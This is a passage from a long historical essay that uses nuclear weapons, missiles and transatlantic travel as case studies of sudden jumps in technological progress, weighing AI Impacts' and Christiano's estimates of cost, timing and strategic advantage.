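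The second argument is convincing for the history that happened because the interval was so short, partly because of how much effort governments made. A society that knew about fission for centuries but spent very little on it might have had time to build a long series of gradually better bombs, if weak bombs were possible.

Grace considered such a society in a second essay the following month, and put more weight on the critical mass. She noticed that a fundamentally better technology often starts out only slightly ahead. Cars with turbojet engines can go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first turbojet cars to beat the speed record did so only narrowly, and then kept improving. She thought the critical mass ruled out a similar start for nuclear weapons, with a first bomb hardly stronger than TNT. Even after hundreds of years of tiny budgets, she thought, people would have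 gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

Her two essays emphasise different but compatible causes. The energy gap explains how much better nuclear explosives could eventually become, and the critical mass helps to explain why so much of that improvement came with the first one.

The energy gap alone does not explain why the first nuclear weapons were so powerful. Fat Man released about 20,000 megajoules per kilogram of its total weight, 4,500 times as much as TNT. That falls in the empty range on Grace's list, between hydrogen and tritium. A bomb can fall there because most of its weight is not fuel. In principle, a heavier or less efficient bomb could fall anywhere in the gap, including just above TNT. Explaining why the first one was not that weak also requires considering the critical mass and the speed of the reaction.

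AI Impacts expects the energy gap to matter beyond weapons. It suggests that nuclear fuel might one day bring a similar jump in the energy people can store per kilogram, though it is less confident about a jump in cost.

### Weak nuclear explosions

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputed Grace's claim that weak nuclear weapons were "basically out" in a comment on the second of her essays. He argued that designers can make nuclear explosions almost as small as they like. The American Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon of the 1960s, could explode with the force of ten tons of TNT, less than half that of the Lochnagar mine, which British tunnellers filled with chemical explosives and set off on the Somme in 1916. A chain reaction that starts too early can also "fizzle", scattering the material before it releases much energy. One suspected North Korean test was so weak that outside observers could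 not tell whether it was a failed nuclear device or a tunnel full of ordinary explosives.

Gwern suggested that three things might explain why no weak weapon came before the first nuclear test in July 1945: the ease of making a full-strength one, the extreme scarcity of uranium and plutonium, and what the military thought it needed. Korzekwa later made a similar argument about scarcity and haste.

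A reply to the comment conceded the point about total energy but suggested that Grace had meant energy per kilogram. The Davy Crockett still far exceeds chemical explosives on that measure. Its projectile weighed about 35 kilograms and had the explosive energy of ten tons of TNT, nearly 300 times its own weight. If it had been the first nuclear weapon, the jump would still have been equivalent to about 4,500 years of progress.

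But the Davy Crockett is a poor guide to a first attempt, because its designers had more than a decade of experience making nuclear weapons small and light. A bomb as heavy as Fat Man with a yield of only ten tons would have been about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, which is barely better than hexanitrobenzene. The discontinuity would then have been about 150 years instead of 7,000. Physics allows such a bomb, so energy per kilogram is not a complete answer to Gwern's objection.

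The reply also argues, more convincingly, that what matters is how much harder a powerful bomb is to make than a weak one. If they are equally hard, nobody has a reason to build the weak one, even if it is possible. This is likely because even a weak explosion needs a critical mass, which is enough fissile material to sustain a chain reaction, and that material was extremely scarce in 1945. Accepting a weaker explosion therefore saves little uranium, whereas a weaker gunpowder explosion can use less powder. The reply's writer did not know whether a weak bomb would have been significantly easier for the United States to make, and asked Gwern, who did not answer in the thread.

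## 1934–1949: why the bomb came in 1945, and what it cost

A kilogram of uranium would have released the same energy in 1925 or 1965 as it did in 1945. The date of the first bomb depended on when physicists discovered fission and how much governments then spent to exploit it. Physicists could have discovered fission four years earlier.

### The missed discovery of 1934

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome exposed one element after another to neutrons from a small glass tube of beryllium powder and radon. Fermi (1934) reported in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* that 47 of the 68 elements tested became radioactive. Typically, a nucleus absorbed a neutron and then turned into the element with the next higher atomic number (the number of protons). Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so Fermi hoped to make number 93.

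Uranium instead gave at least five kinds of radioactivity, each fading at its own rate. The group concentrated on one that halved every 13 minutes. When they dissolved the uranium, added a manganese salt and made the manganese settle out, this radioactivity came out with it, while known heavy elements stayed in solution. This ruled out uranium itself and nearly every element down to lead, number 82. They did not check for lighter elements because nobody had seen a neutron knock anything larger than a helium nucleus out of an atom, which lowers the atomic number by only two. Element 93 was expected to behave like manganese, so Fermi suggested that they might have made it. He thought it was too early for a definite theory, but others were less cautious. The following May, Science News published *Element 93 Discovery Is Now Confirmed by American* (1935).

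The German chemist Ida Noddack objected within the year. According to the German Chemical Society's article *Die Entdeckung des Rheniums und die Voraussage der Kernzertrümmerung* (2009), she showed by experiment that many elements of medium weight also settle out with manganese. Fermi had not tested for those elements. She thought it conceivable that "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments", as translated in *Nuclear fission and fusion in a random-walk model* (2022).

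Noddack was right. Pearson (2015) explains in *On the belated discovery of fission* that the radioactivity Fermi had assigned to a new heavy element came from technetium, element 43, which is a fragment of split uranium. Technetium is directly below manganese in the periodic table, so the two behave alike. Noddack and her husband had announced the discovery of this same element in 1925, but nobody had been able to confirm it. Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, later suggested that this claim had made her seem unreliable.

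Physicists also had a theoretical reason to dismiss her idea. George Gamow had explained in 1928 how helium nuclei escape from heavy atoms, and by his theory a uranium nucleus struck by a slow neutron was 10⁴⁵³ times more likely to emit a helium nucleus than to split into equal halves. The calculation assumed that the neutron acts directly on the piece that leaves, and that the rest of the nucleus takes no part. In 1936 Niels Bohr undermined this assumption by proposing that the whole nucleus shares the neutron's energy. But Meitner and Frisch were the first to realize, at the end of 1938, that a nucleus might then wobble like a drop of liquid and break in two.

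Several experimenters came close to discovering fission earlier. Fermi looked for helium nuclei from irradiated uranium, and wrapped the sample in thin aluminium foil to block the ones uranium emits naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently recorded the large electrical pulses that the fragments produce, but blamed faulty electronics. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, and Meitner told him to throw the result away. He and Otto Hahn established in December 1938 that irradiated uranium does contain barium.

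Two of Fermi's collaborators later thought that physicists could have discovered fission as early as 1935. Pearson agrees that Frisch's confirming experiment would have been no harder in 1935. The discovery could hardly have come much later than it did. Laboratories in Europe and North America confirmed the result within weeks, according to *Nuclear fission* (2026). The physicist Ernest Lawrence wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept the result secret, his colleague Philip Abelson's work would have led to the discovery of fission within a few weeks. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes Lawrence in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014), also thinks that someone else would soon have discovered it.

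About six and a half years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear test. Had fission been discovered in early 1935, the same interval would put the test in the second half of 1941, but governments at peace might not have moved so fast. Szilard hoped his secret patent on the chain reaction would persuade the British authorities to fund research, but it did not. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian argues that they had good reason not to be persuaded, because Szilard was describing a reaction that nobody had observed. Even in 1939, after fission was established, Fermi thought bombs too speculative to worry about much.

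Pearson suggests that an earlier discovery might have led to nuclear attacks earlier in the war. Fear of the bomb might also have prevented the war, or started it sooner as each side tried to destroy the other's nuclear plants.

### Five governments and the same physics

The American effort began slowly. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him about fission, and Roosevelt set up a committee that paid for modest experiments. By early 1941 its members had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but unlikely to be ready soon. Wellerstein thinks that if the effort had stayed at this level, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

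British scientists changed American minds about the bomb. In 1941, the committee that the British government set up after the Frisch–Peierls memorandum concluded that a bomb would be too hard for Britain to build but might not be very hard for the United States. It sent a report to Washington, where the chairman of the American committee failed to pass it on. The physicist Mark Oliphant eventually crossed the Atlantic to find out what had happened to it, and persuaded Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran American wartime research. Bush took over the uranium work in late 1941, and about a year later the army began to expand it to an industrial scale.

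Wellerstein doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference, because some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He gives far more weight to the British report and to Bush, whom he considers probably the most important person in starting the project. On this account, physicists' knowledge of fission was not enough to guarantee a wartime bomb. American physicists had known about fission for more than two years when their committee advised that a bomb was a distant prospect.

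Fear of Germany helped to start the work. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes how scientists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, dreaded that Hitler's army would get nuclear weapons first. But that fear cannot explain why the work continued at full speed to the end. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (2025), Makhijani argues that the project's leaders then accelerated the work so that they could use bombs before the war ended. He writes for a group that campaigns for disarmament, but his dates fit Wellerstein's account of a project rushing through its last months.

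Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Wellerstein says German scientists were not far behind in understanding it, despite some errors. But the government never moved from laboratory research to industrial production, which was necessary to separate uranium-235 however good the theory was. Wellerstein considers the lack of industrial production much more important than the popular question of whether Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, fully understood chain reactions.

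Japan had even less to work with and lacked enough uranium for a bomb. Grunge's *Is This What The World Would Look Like*, a popular article, describes blueprints for uranium-enrichment centrifuges with a completion date of 19 August 1945, four days after Japan announced its surrender. Most of the records probably did not survive the surrender, so it is uncertain how far the work had progressed.

The Soviet Union ran a small programme during the war and turned it into a crash effort only after Hiroshima. It tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by the artificial intelligence researcher Paul Christiano, discusses the military value of an early lead, and its readers debated how the Soviet Union had caught up so fast. One credited spies who stole core technologies and a command economy that could assign vast numbers of people to the task despite the country's poverty.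 The most famous of the spies was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, whose case the historian discusses in an interview with D'Agostino (2021). Another reader thought that spying mattered less, because the most valuable secret was that a bomb would work at all, and the Americans had revealed that by bombing Japan.

These five programmes are better evidence about the bomb's timing than about its size. All five governments had access to the same basic physics, but only the United States built the factories and finished a bomb during the war. It was also the richest of the five and had no bombers over its cities, so the comparison cannot separate willingness to spend from ability to spend. The Soviet bomb is weak evidence that physics determined the size. It was about as powerful as Fat Man, but its designers had closely copied Fat Man, so the similarity reveals little about what an independent first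 attempt would have achieved.

Even the American programme could easily have failed to build a bomb by 1945. The engineers had planned to use the same simple design for uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of the metal into another. But plutonium gives off too many stray neutrons for this to work, so they had to switch to a much harder method, squeezing a plutonium ball evenly from all sides with conventional explosives. According to an article on HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, it was far from inevitable that they would solve this problem, or the problem of extracting uranium-235, by 1945.

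### What two billion dollars bought

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost to the end of 1945 at $1,889,604,000 at the prices of the time, and converts this to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars using an index of labour costs. American consumer prices are now a little over 18 times as high as in 1945, so the cost is roughly $35 billion in 2026 dollars.

Grace gives a different figure in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, writing that America spent "nominal $19Bn". Nominal means in the dollars of the time, so this is ten times too high. She may have used an inflation-adjusted total, since AI Impacts gives one of $20 billion elsewhere, but a misplaced decimal point is at least as likely. She described the sum as roughly 1 per cent of American GDP in 1943, which was about $200 billion, so her percentage matches a cost of $1.9 billion.

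This was a large but affordable sum for the United States. About $7 of every $1,000 it spent on the war went to the bomb. By the estimates in *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the American research institute Brookings, the country spent about three times as much on tanks.

Most of the money went on factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the army enriched uranium, received 63 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, received 21 per cent. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received only 4 per cent. Wellerstein therefore regards the project more as industrial production than as scientific research. Bohr had predicted that making a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory, and when he saw the project he reportedly told a colleague that the Americans had done so.

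The government could have spent less if it had been in less of a hurry. The army built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different method. Together they accounted for 53 per cent of the total cost. It also paid for heavy water plants in case the Hanford reactors could not run with graphite. With more time, the army could have tested one method before paying for the next. After the first nuclear test, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, suggested reworking the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb into several bombs of the more efficient design. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, refused because he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

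In late 1942, Bush forecast that the project would cost $400 million and start producing bombs around the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945. It cost nearly five times as much but was only about half a year late. Wellerstein calls the accurate date something of a coincidence, since the engineers did not follow the route Bush expected. Still, Bush predicted the timing to within a year by estimating how long construction would take, while nothing in the long record of chemical explosives suggested that a change was coming.

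Grace's explanation for the expense starts with physics. If the least powerful practical bomb is already enormous, a government cannot start with a small purchase. She compared it to toothpaste that only comes in buckets, which people might still buy if there were no smaller tubes. The war then gave the government a reason to pay extra for speed. She also noted that the Manhattan Project cost much more than other countries' later nuclear weapons programmes, which fits this account.

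More factories meant more uranium and plutonium, and so more bombs, sooner, but they did not raise the energy in each kilogram. With half the production capacity, the army would have waited longer to collect enough plutonium for Fat Man, and would then have had much the same bomb. Spending less on design at Los Alamos might have led to a cruder weapon, but that work was a small share of the budget.

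### The cost of an explosion

AI Impacts compared early atomic bombs with conventional explosives by cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb once the factories exist, while average cost also includes the factories and research.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Basis of the figure | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 | price of the chemical, adjusted for its weaker explosion | casing, aircraft, crews |
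| TNT | $10,400 | 44 cents a pound in old prices | casing, aircraft, crews |
| Early atomic bomb, marginal | $16,800 | $25 million a bomb in 1945 | factories, research, aircraft, crews |
| Early atomic bomb, average | $111,000 | $20 billion shared among nine bombs | aircraft, crews |

At face value, an additional atomic bomb cost about 60 per cent more than the same explosive energy in TNT, and a bomb cost more than ten times as much if its share of the project's cost is included. These figures are too rough for fine comparisons.

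AI Impacts dates the TNT price to 1920, but its footnote cites congressional hearings from 1917 and 1918. Prices in general rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920, so the table should probably list TNT at nearly $14,000 a ton. An earlier post by Grace supports the correction. It compares the bomb's $25 million cost with $21 million for the equivalent TNT, a ratio that also implies about $14,000 a ton. (The post describes a 200-kiloton bomb, but its figures work only for 20 kilotons.) Either way, the price comes from the First World War, so it is weak evidence of what TNT cost in the Second.

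The estimate of the atomic bomb's marginal cost comes from an anecdote. Before the flight to Nagasaki, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered about $25 million. Wellerstein says that nobody really kept track of the cost of individual bombs. His breakdown separates about $508 million of operating costs from the cost of building the plants, which allows a rough check. Brookings counts four devices from the war, including the one tested in July 1945 and one that was never used. Dividing the operating costs equally among them gives $127 million each, or about $85,000 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars. That is too high for a marginal cost, since much of the money was spent starting up the plants, but it suggests that Sweeney's figure could be several times too low.

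The average cost is too low because AI Impacts treats the Brookings total of about $20 billion as 2014 dollars, but Brookings used 1996 dollars, which were worth more. AI Impacts also cites an estimate of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which would raise the average to about $144,000 per ton. The average would also fall with each additional bomb, because the factories were already built. A hundred bombs at $25 million each would cost $2.5 billion, somewhat more than the entire wartime project.

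Leaving out aircraft makes conventional explosives look much cheaper than they were to use. A B-29, the American bomber that dropped both atomic bombs, could carry at most about ten tons of conventional bombs, so delivering 20,000 tons of explosive would have taken at least 2,000 flights, each with fuel, a crew and some risk of loss. But counting only explosive energy overstates the atomic bomb's advantage, because a single huge blast concentrates much of its energy on the same spot. The area a blast destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of its energy. In principle, leaving aside fire and radiation, 20,000 well-spaced one-ton bombs would flatten about 27 times the area that one 20,000-ton bomb would.

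Christiano compared the cost of killing people instead. He put conventional firebombing at about $10,000 per death and assumed that an atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. By these figures, killing as many people as the two atomic bombs did would have taken $2 billion of firebombing, about the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. His $10,000 figure came from an estimate of £5,000, which he was unsure how to convert. At the wartime rate of about four dollars to the pound, firebombing would have cost twice as much as he assumed. But 100,000 deaths is a high estimate for each bomb, particularly at Nagasaki, and neither city was on guard against a single aircraft.

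The early atomic bomb was not obviously cheaper than conventional explosives per unit of explosive energy, though it may have been modestly cheaper per unit of destruction once the cost of delivery is included. A large saving came later. Christiano estimated that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs, they cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths. AI Impacts calculates a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for the weapons in a 2013 American plan, although some of them may have been refurbished rather than new.

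Grace considered two explanations for why cost changed so little at first when power changed so much. The first was that people might adopt technologies as soon as they are worth their price, so none is ever a sudden bargain. She rejected this for the bomb because nobody had considered nuclear weapons earlier and judged them too expensive. The second, which she suggested in a later essay, was that the bomb could have been a bargain, but the United States spent most of the potential saving on getting it sooner. The three parallel enrichment plants fit this explanation. If it is right, the war was part of the reason that cost did not jump.

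### Four years without a rival

Christiano estimated that nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin. He thought a four-year lead would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on its rivals, and that two years would probably be too short. He thought no other technology gave such an advantage with so short a lead. He offered these as rough guesses and asked people who knew the history to correct them.

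The United States had almost exactly that lead. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years, one month and 13 days later. In between, the Soviet government tightened its control over eastern Europe, and from June 1948 to May 1949 it blockaded West Berlin. The American monopoly may have made Soviet leaders more careful, but they did not submit.

Several of Christiano's readers argued that the United States could not have forced them to. It had few bombs. One reader put the 1948 arsenal at fewer than 100, and another at barely a dozen, most of them unusable for lack of maintenance. American bombers were slow compared with the new jet fighters, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown little about how they would fare against alert defences, especially over a country as large as the Soviet Union. The United States also could not safely have used every bomb in a first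 attack, because it would have had none left while the Soviet army was still able to invade western Europe. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was in secret places that American planners could not have targeted.

The planners also did not know how long their lead would last. One reader noted that some expected the Soviet Union to need 10 or 20 years to build a bomb. A government that expects to stay ahead for another decade has little reason to start a war at once, even if knowing the true date of the Soviet bomb would give it one.

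Other participants thought that the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured an attack before the Soviet Union could build its own weapons. One participant suggested that American leaders rejected this because killing millions of people outside self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. On this view, a country can have a decisive military lead and still achieve nothing with it because its leaders are unwilling to use it.

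The monopoly cannot settle that disagreement, because nobody attempted the attack. But it is evidence against inferring political control from explosive power alone. In 1945 the United States had bombs thousands of times more powerful for their weight than TNT, but for several years it had neither a large stock nor a reliable way to deliver them against strong defences. Christiano's estimate seems more plausible for a government with hundreds of bombs and a four-year lead than for the United States, which spent most of those four years building up its first hundred.

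A reader also disputed his claim that the bomb needed a shorter lead than any other technology, arguing that four years of progress in fighter aircraft, tanks or code-breaking, delivered all at once, would have decided the Second World War. That may overstate the case for some of these, but military technology was improving so fast that a four-year lead in several fields would have been formidable. The bomb's jump in energy per kilogram was far larger than any improvement in tanks or aircraft, but its military advantage need not have been proportionally larger.

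Social factors explain the bomb's timing best. Without the British report, American industry and the war, a similar weapon would probably have come later. Social factors also explain much of the bomb's limited effect before 1949, because governments decided how many to build and whether to threaten anyone with them. They explain little of the jump's size. If the same bomb had first appeared in 1965, the discontinuity would have been about 6,980 years instead of about 7,000.

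## 1950–1969: hydrogen bombs, missiles and the first trend curves

The atomic bomb made the hydrogen bomb possible. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Because these nuclei repel one another, fusion needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees. Nothing on Earth could heat a large amount of fuel that much until the first fission bomb exploded. American physicists were already discussing in 1942 whether a fission explosion could ignite heavy hydrogen.

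### The hydrogen bomb

Physicists could estimate the energy released by fusion in advance from atomic masses, as they could for fission. Deuterium is hydrogen with one neutron in its nucleus, and tritium is hydrogen with two. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, their five particles release 17.6 million electron volts. Fission releases about 200 million from the 235 particles of a uranium nucleus.

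fusion: 17.6 ÷ 5 = 3.5 million electron volts per particle

fission: 200 ÷ 235 = 0.85 million electron volts per particle

A kilogram of this fuel therefore holds about four times as much energy as a kilogram of uranium. (Ordinary hydrogen holds more, but it fuses far too slowly for a bomb.)

By Grace's figures, the best explosive of 1960 was about 1,100 times as powerful for its weight as the Nagasaki bomb, far more than a factor of four can explain. Most of that gain came from getting energy out of more of the weapon's weight. Designers of a fission bomb have to keep its uranium or plutonium below the critical mass until firing, which limits how much they can put in. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so they can add as much as an aircraft can carry. Many designs also wrap the fuel in ordinary uranium, which the fast neutrons from fusion can split.

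At the pace chemical explosives improved before 1945, a 1,100-fold gain would have taken about another 6,200 years. But nobody in 1950 would have used the history of gunpowder to forecast nuclear weapons, and fission bombs had existed for only five years.

The energy estimate also gave no date for the first hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build one. They had no workable design, and they objected on moral grounds to a weapon with no natural limit on its power. Other physicists, among them Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, pressed for it, and in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue. Calculations later that year showed that Teller's preferred design would probably not work. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician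 Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which the energy of a fission bomb compresses the fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. The United States tested a device of this kind in November 1952, and it exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons).

Truman committed the United States to the hydrogen bomb a year before anyone knew how to build it. A forecaster in 1949 who knew all the relevant physics would still have had to guess the outcome of a political fight and the date of an invention.

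Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, recalls that the hydrogen bomb followed the fission bomb so closely that most scientists at first expected fusion reactors to be little harder to build than fission reactors. But further research revealed previously unknown instabilities in hot gas held by magnetic fields. Ayres compares the problem to a chasm in a plain that looks flat until the traveller is close.

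### Castle Bravo

The first hydrogen device used liquid deuterium and was far too bulky for an aircraft to carry. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States detonated a more practical design fuelled by a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

The fuel contained both natural isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, which then fuses with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute nothing, but fast neutrons turn it into tritium too, and each such reaction also releases a neutron that can cause more reactions.

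The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, a modest error compared with the thousandfold growth in the energy of bombs since 1945. Because the reach of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, the blast reached only about 36 per cent further than planned. The fallout was much more serious. Nielsen writes that it seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation and caused many deaths, although the number is disputed.

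The Bravo designers left out an important reaction, whereas Frisch and Peierls had gone wrong in 1940 by using a bad value for a reaction they knew about. A laboratory measurement with fast neutrons might have revealed the Bravo mistake, but a trend in earlier yields could not have, because it held no information about lithium-7. Nielsen compares the error with a 1946 calculation in which physicists correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Both calculations depended on estimates of how readily nuclei react, and such predictions can be wrong if they omit a reaction that matters.

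### Speed that had to wait for range

Trends are more useful for predicting another kind of jump. A new technology can improve faster than an old one for years without setting a record because it cannot yet do the job. When it reaches a threshold on some other measure, all its earlier improvement appears in the record at once.

Ayres gives an example from steelmaking. Producing steel in bulk requires a furnace hotter than about 1,540°C. Raising furnace temperatures from 1,300°C to 1,350°C was worth little because it made no major new product possible, but going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C was worth a great deal. Henry Bessemer and his rivals worked on the problem in the 1850s because they saw this opportunity.

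In crossings of the Atlantic, the threshold was distance. Two collections of records, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), give these jumps since 1884:

| Year | Vehicle | Average speed (knots) | Size of the jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon*, a steamship | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
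| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor, an airliner | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation, an airliner | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7, a Soviet missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| 1973 | Concorde, a supersonic airliner | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71, a spy plane | 1,569 | 21 |

The last two count as records only for vehicles that carry people.

In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace points out that if the plane could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in June 1919, flying from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. In the 16 years since the Wrights' first flight, speed had grown about fourfold, doubling every eight years,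 while range had grown roughly ten-thousandfold, doubling about every 14 months.

An American flying boat had crossed a few weeks before them, but it made six stops and the journey took 23 days. Steamships had taken only about six days since the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Until aeroplanes could cross without long stops, their speed in the air hardly affected this metric.

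The jump was also bigger because aeroplanes took time to acquire the range to cross the Atlantic. The figure of 351 years implies that ships were gaining about 0.22 knots a year. If aeroplanes had acquired the necessary range in 1911, when at the same rate of improvement they would have flown at about 60 miles an hour (52 knots), the jump would have been about 115 years, a third of its actual size. Anything that advanced or delayed long-range flying therefore changed both the date of the jump and its size. The Daily Mail suspended its large prize for the crossing during the First World War, but the war also produced the bomber that Alcock and Brown flew. The size of the atomic bomb's jump, by contrast, hardly depended on its date.

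Before 1919, a plot of Atlantic crossing speeds would have shown only ships getting slowly faster. Someone who also plotted the range and speed of aeroplanes would have seen that a jump was coming.

### A range that requires a speed

An aeroplane can cross an ocean slowly if it carries enough fuel. A ballistic missile cannot. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then it coasts like a thrown stone, so the distance it travels depends on how fast it is going when they stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest range comes from a launch at 45 degrees:

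range = speed² ÷ gravity

speed = √(2,575,000 metres × 9.8 metres per second²) = about 5,020 metres per second

horizontal part = 5,020 × 0.707 = about 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots

The distance here is 1,600 miles, and the result agrees with Grace's figure of about 7,000 knots. The curve of the Earth slightly lowers the required speed. No aircraft of the time came close to it. An American rocket plane had reached about 1,800 knots in 1956, but could sustain that for only a few moments.

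In August 1957, the R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. It cut the shortest time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts is unsure of the R-7's exact speed, but calculates that a missile would have had to average less than 2,314 knots to keep the jump below a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. A missile that slow would have fallen into the sea less than 300 kilometres from its launch site, about the range of Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944.

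The missile's speed is more certain than the claim that it came at least a hundred years early. AI Impacts' figures imply a straight-line trend of about 19 knots a year, and at that rate 10,000 knots is roughly 500 years of progress. On an exponential curve through the flights of 1919 and 1945, speed doubles every 18 years and the missile was only about 80 years early. That is still a large jump, but it would fall short of the survey's hundred-year mark.

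Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump, because rockets were gaining speed faster than aircraft. A rough test supports her. The V-2 reached about 1,600 metres per second, and in 1949 the American Bumper, a small rocket on top of a V-2, reached about 2,300. At that pace, rockets would have reached 5,000 metres per second around 1960. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and Bumper carried no weapon, so it is partly luck that this date is close to the actual one. A physicist in 1945 could have calculated the speed of arrival from the width of the ocean, without using a trend.

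The date of the first long-range missile was harder to predict. Vannevar Bush, who had accurately forecast the date of the atomic bomb, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years, but one flew less than twelve years later. The United States did not hurry to build one, which Air Force/Space Digest's *Dawn of the Missile Age* attributes to tiny post-war budgets, a preference for crewed bombers, and confidence in the nuclear monopoly.

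Hydrogen bombs then made long-range missiles more attractive. Early guidance systems could miss a distant target by miles, too far for a small warhead to destroy it. A bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima destroys buildings about ten times as far away, so a missile carrying one can miss by about ten times as much and still destroy its target. More powerful warheads therefore lowered another threshold, the accuracy a long-range missile needed to be useful.

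### Envelope curves

Forecasting technology became a profession in these years. The National Academies suggest that its modern form began with *Toward New Horizons*, a 1945 report to the US Army Air Forces by a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán. Lenz (1959) set out the field's methods in an MIT thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*.

One forecasting method, the envelope curve, was meant to allow for inventions that nobody had yet made. The speed of any one kind of vehicle tends to rise steeply and then level off as it nears its practical limit, and by then a different kind has often overtaken it. A forecaster can draw a single smooth curve over the tops of the separate speed curves and extend it. In doing so, the forecaster assumes that a new kind of vehicle will appear in time to keep speeds on the curve, but doesn't specify what it will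 be.

Robert Ayres, who wrote the 1987 report and a 1969 textbook on forecasting, defended envelope curves. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) connects them with the argument that an economy has a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break with them. That is a reasonable starting assumption when demand is steady and many people are searching for the next improvement, but it gives no reason to think that a faster vehicle is physically possible. By 1987 Ayres was stressing barriers set by the laws of nature. He thought breakthroughs were not random and that experts usually saw them coming, but that their exact timing was very hard to predict. Hetman (1977), in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a survey for NATO, likewise called the assumption of continuity a serious limitation of projecting trends.

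The American rocket engineer and science-fiction writer G. Harry Stine used such a curve with far less caution in his essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, part of an article that *PREDICTION* (Sullivan, 1996) dates to May 1961. He plotted how fast people could travel on foot and by horse, ship, train, aeroplane and rocket. Some of his points were poor. He had ships reaching about 40 miles an hour by 1800, but the *Oregon* averaged 21 miles an hour when it set an Atlantic record in 1884.

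Stine's aeroplane figures show how much a forecast depended on the shape of the curve. Speeds rose from 30 miles an hour in 1903 to twice the speed of sound, about 1,300 miles an hour, in 1952. They doubled every nine years on average, and at that rate people would reach orbital speed, about 17,500 miles an hour, in 1986. At the faster pace of the last five years of the figures, they would reach it in 1971. According to Stine, science-fiction writers had used a plain exponential and generally expected space flight around 1975. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. To predict a date that early, a forecaster needed a curve that rose faster than an exponential.

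Pooled expert forecasts of spaceflight improved once there were rockets to base them on. An editor's introduction to Stine's essay describes two timetables that *Look* magazine compiled from well-informed people. The first, at the start of 1958, predicted a human in orbit between 1970 and 1980. The second, in January 1960, gave the end of 1961 for a human in orbit and 1967 to 1969 for the first person on the Moon, and both dates proved correct. It also listed the Echo satellite for 1963, three years after its actual launch. Between the two timetables, both superpowers had begun spending heavily on space, and the experts could base their estimates on actual programmes.

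### Curves that went on rising

Stine's speed curve rose so steeply that it became vertical at 1982, and he concluded that vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds" by then, or perhaps sooner. On his other curves, by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and anyone born after 2000 would have an unlimited lifespan, barring accidents. He thought it highly probable that controlled fusion had already worked in the laboratory and would be commercial within years.

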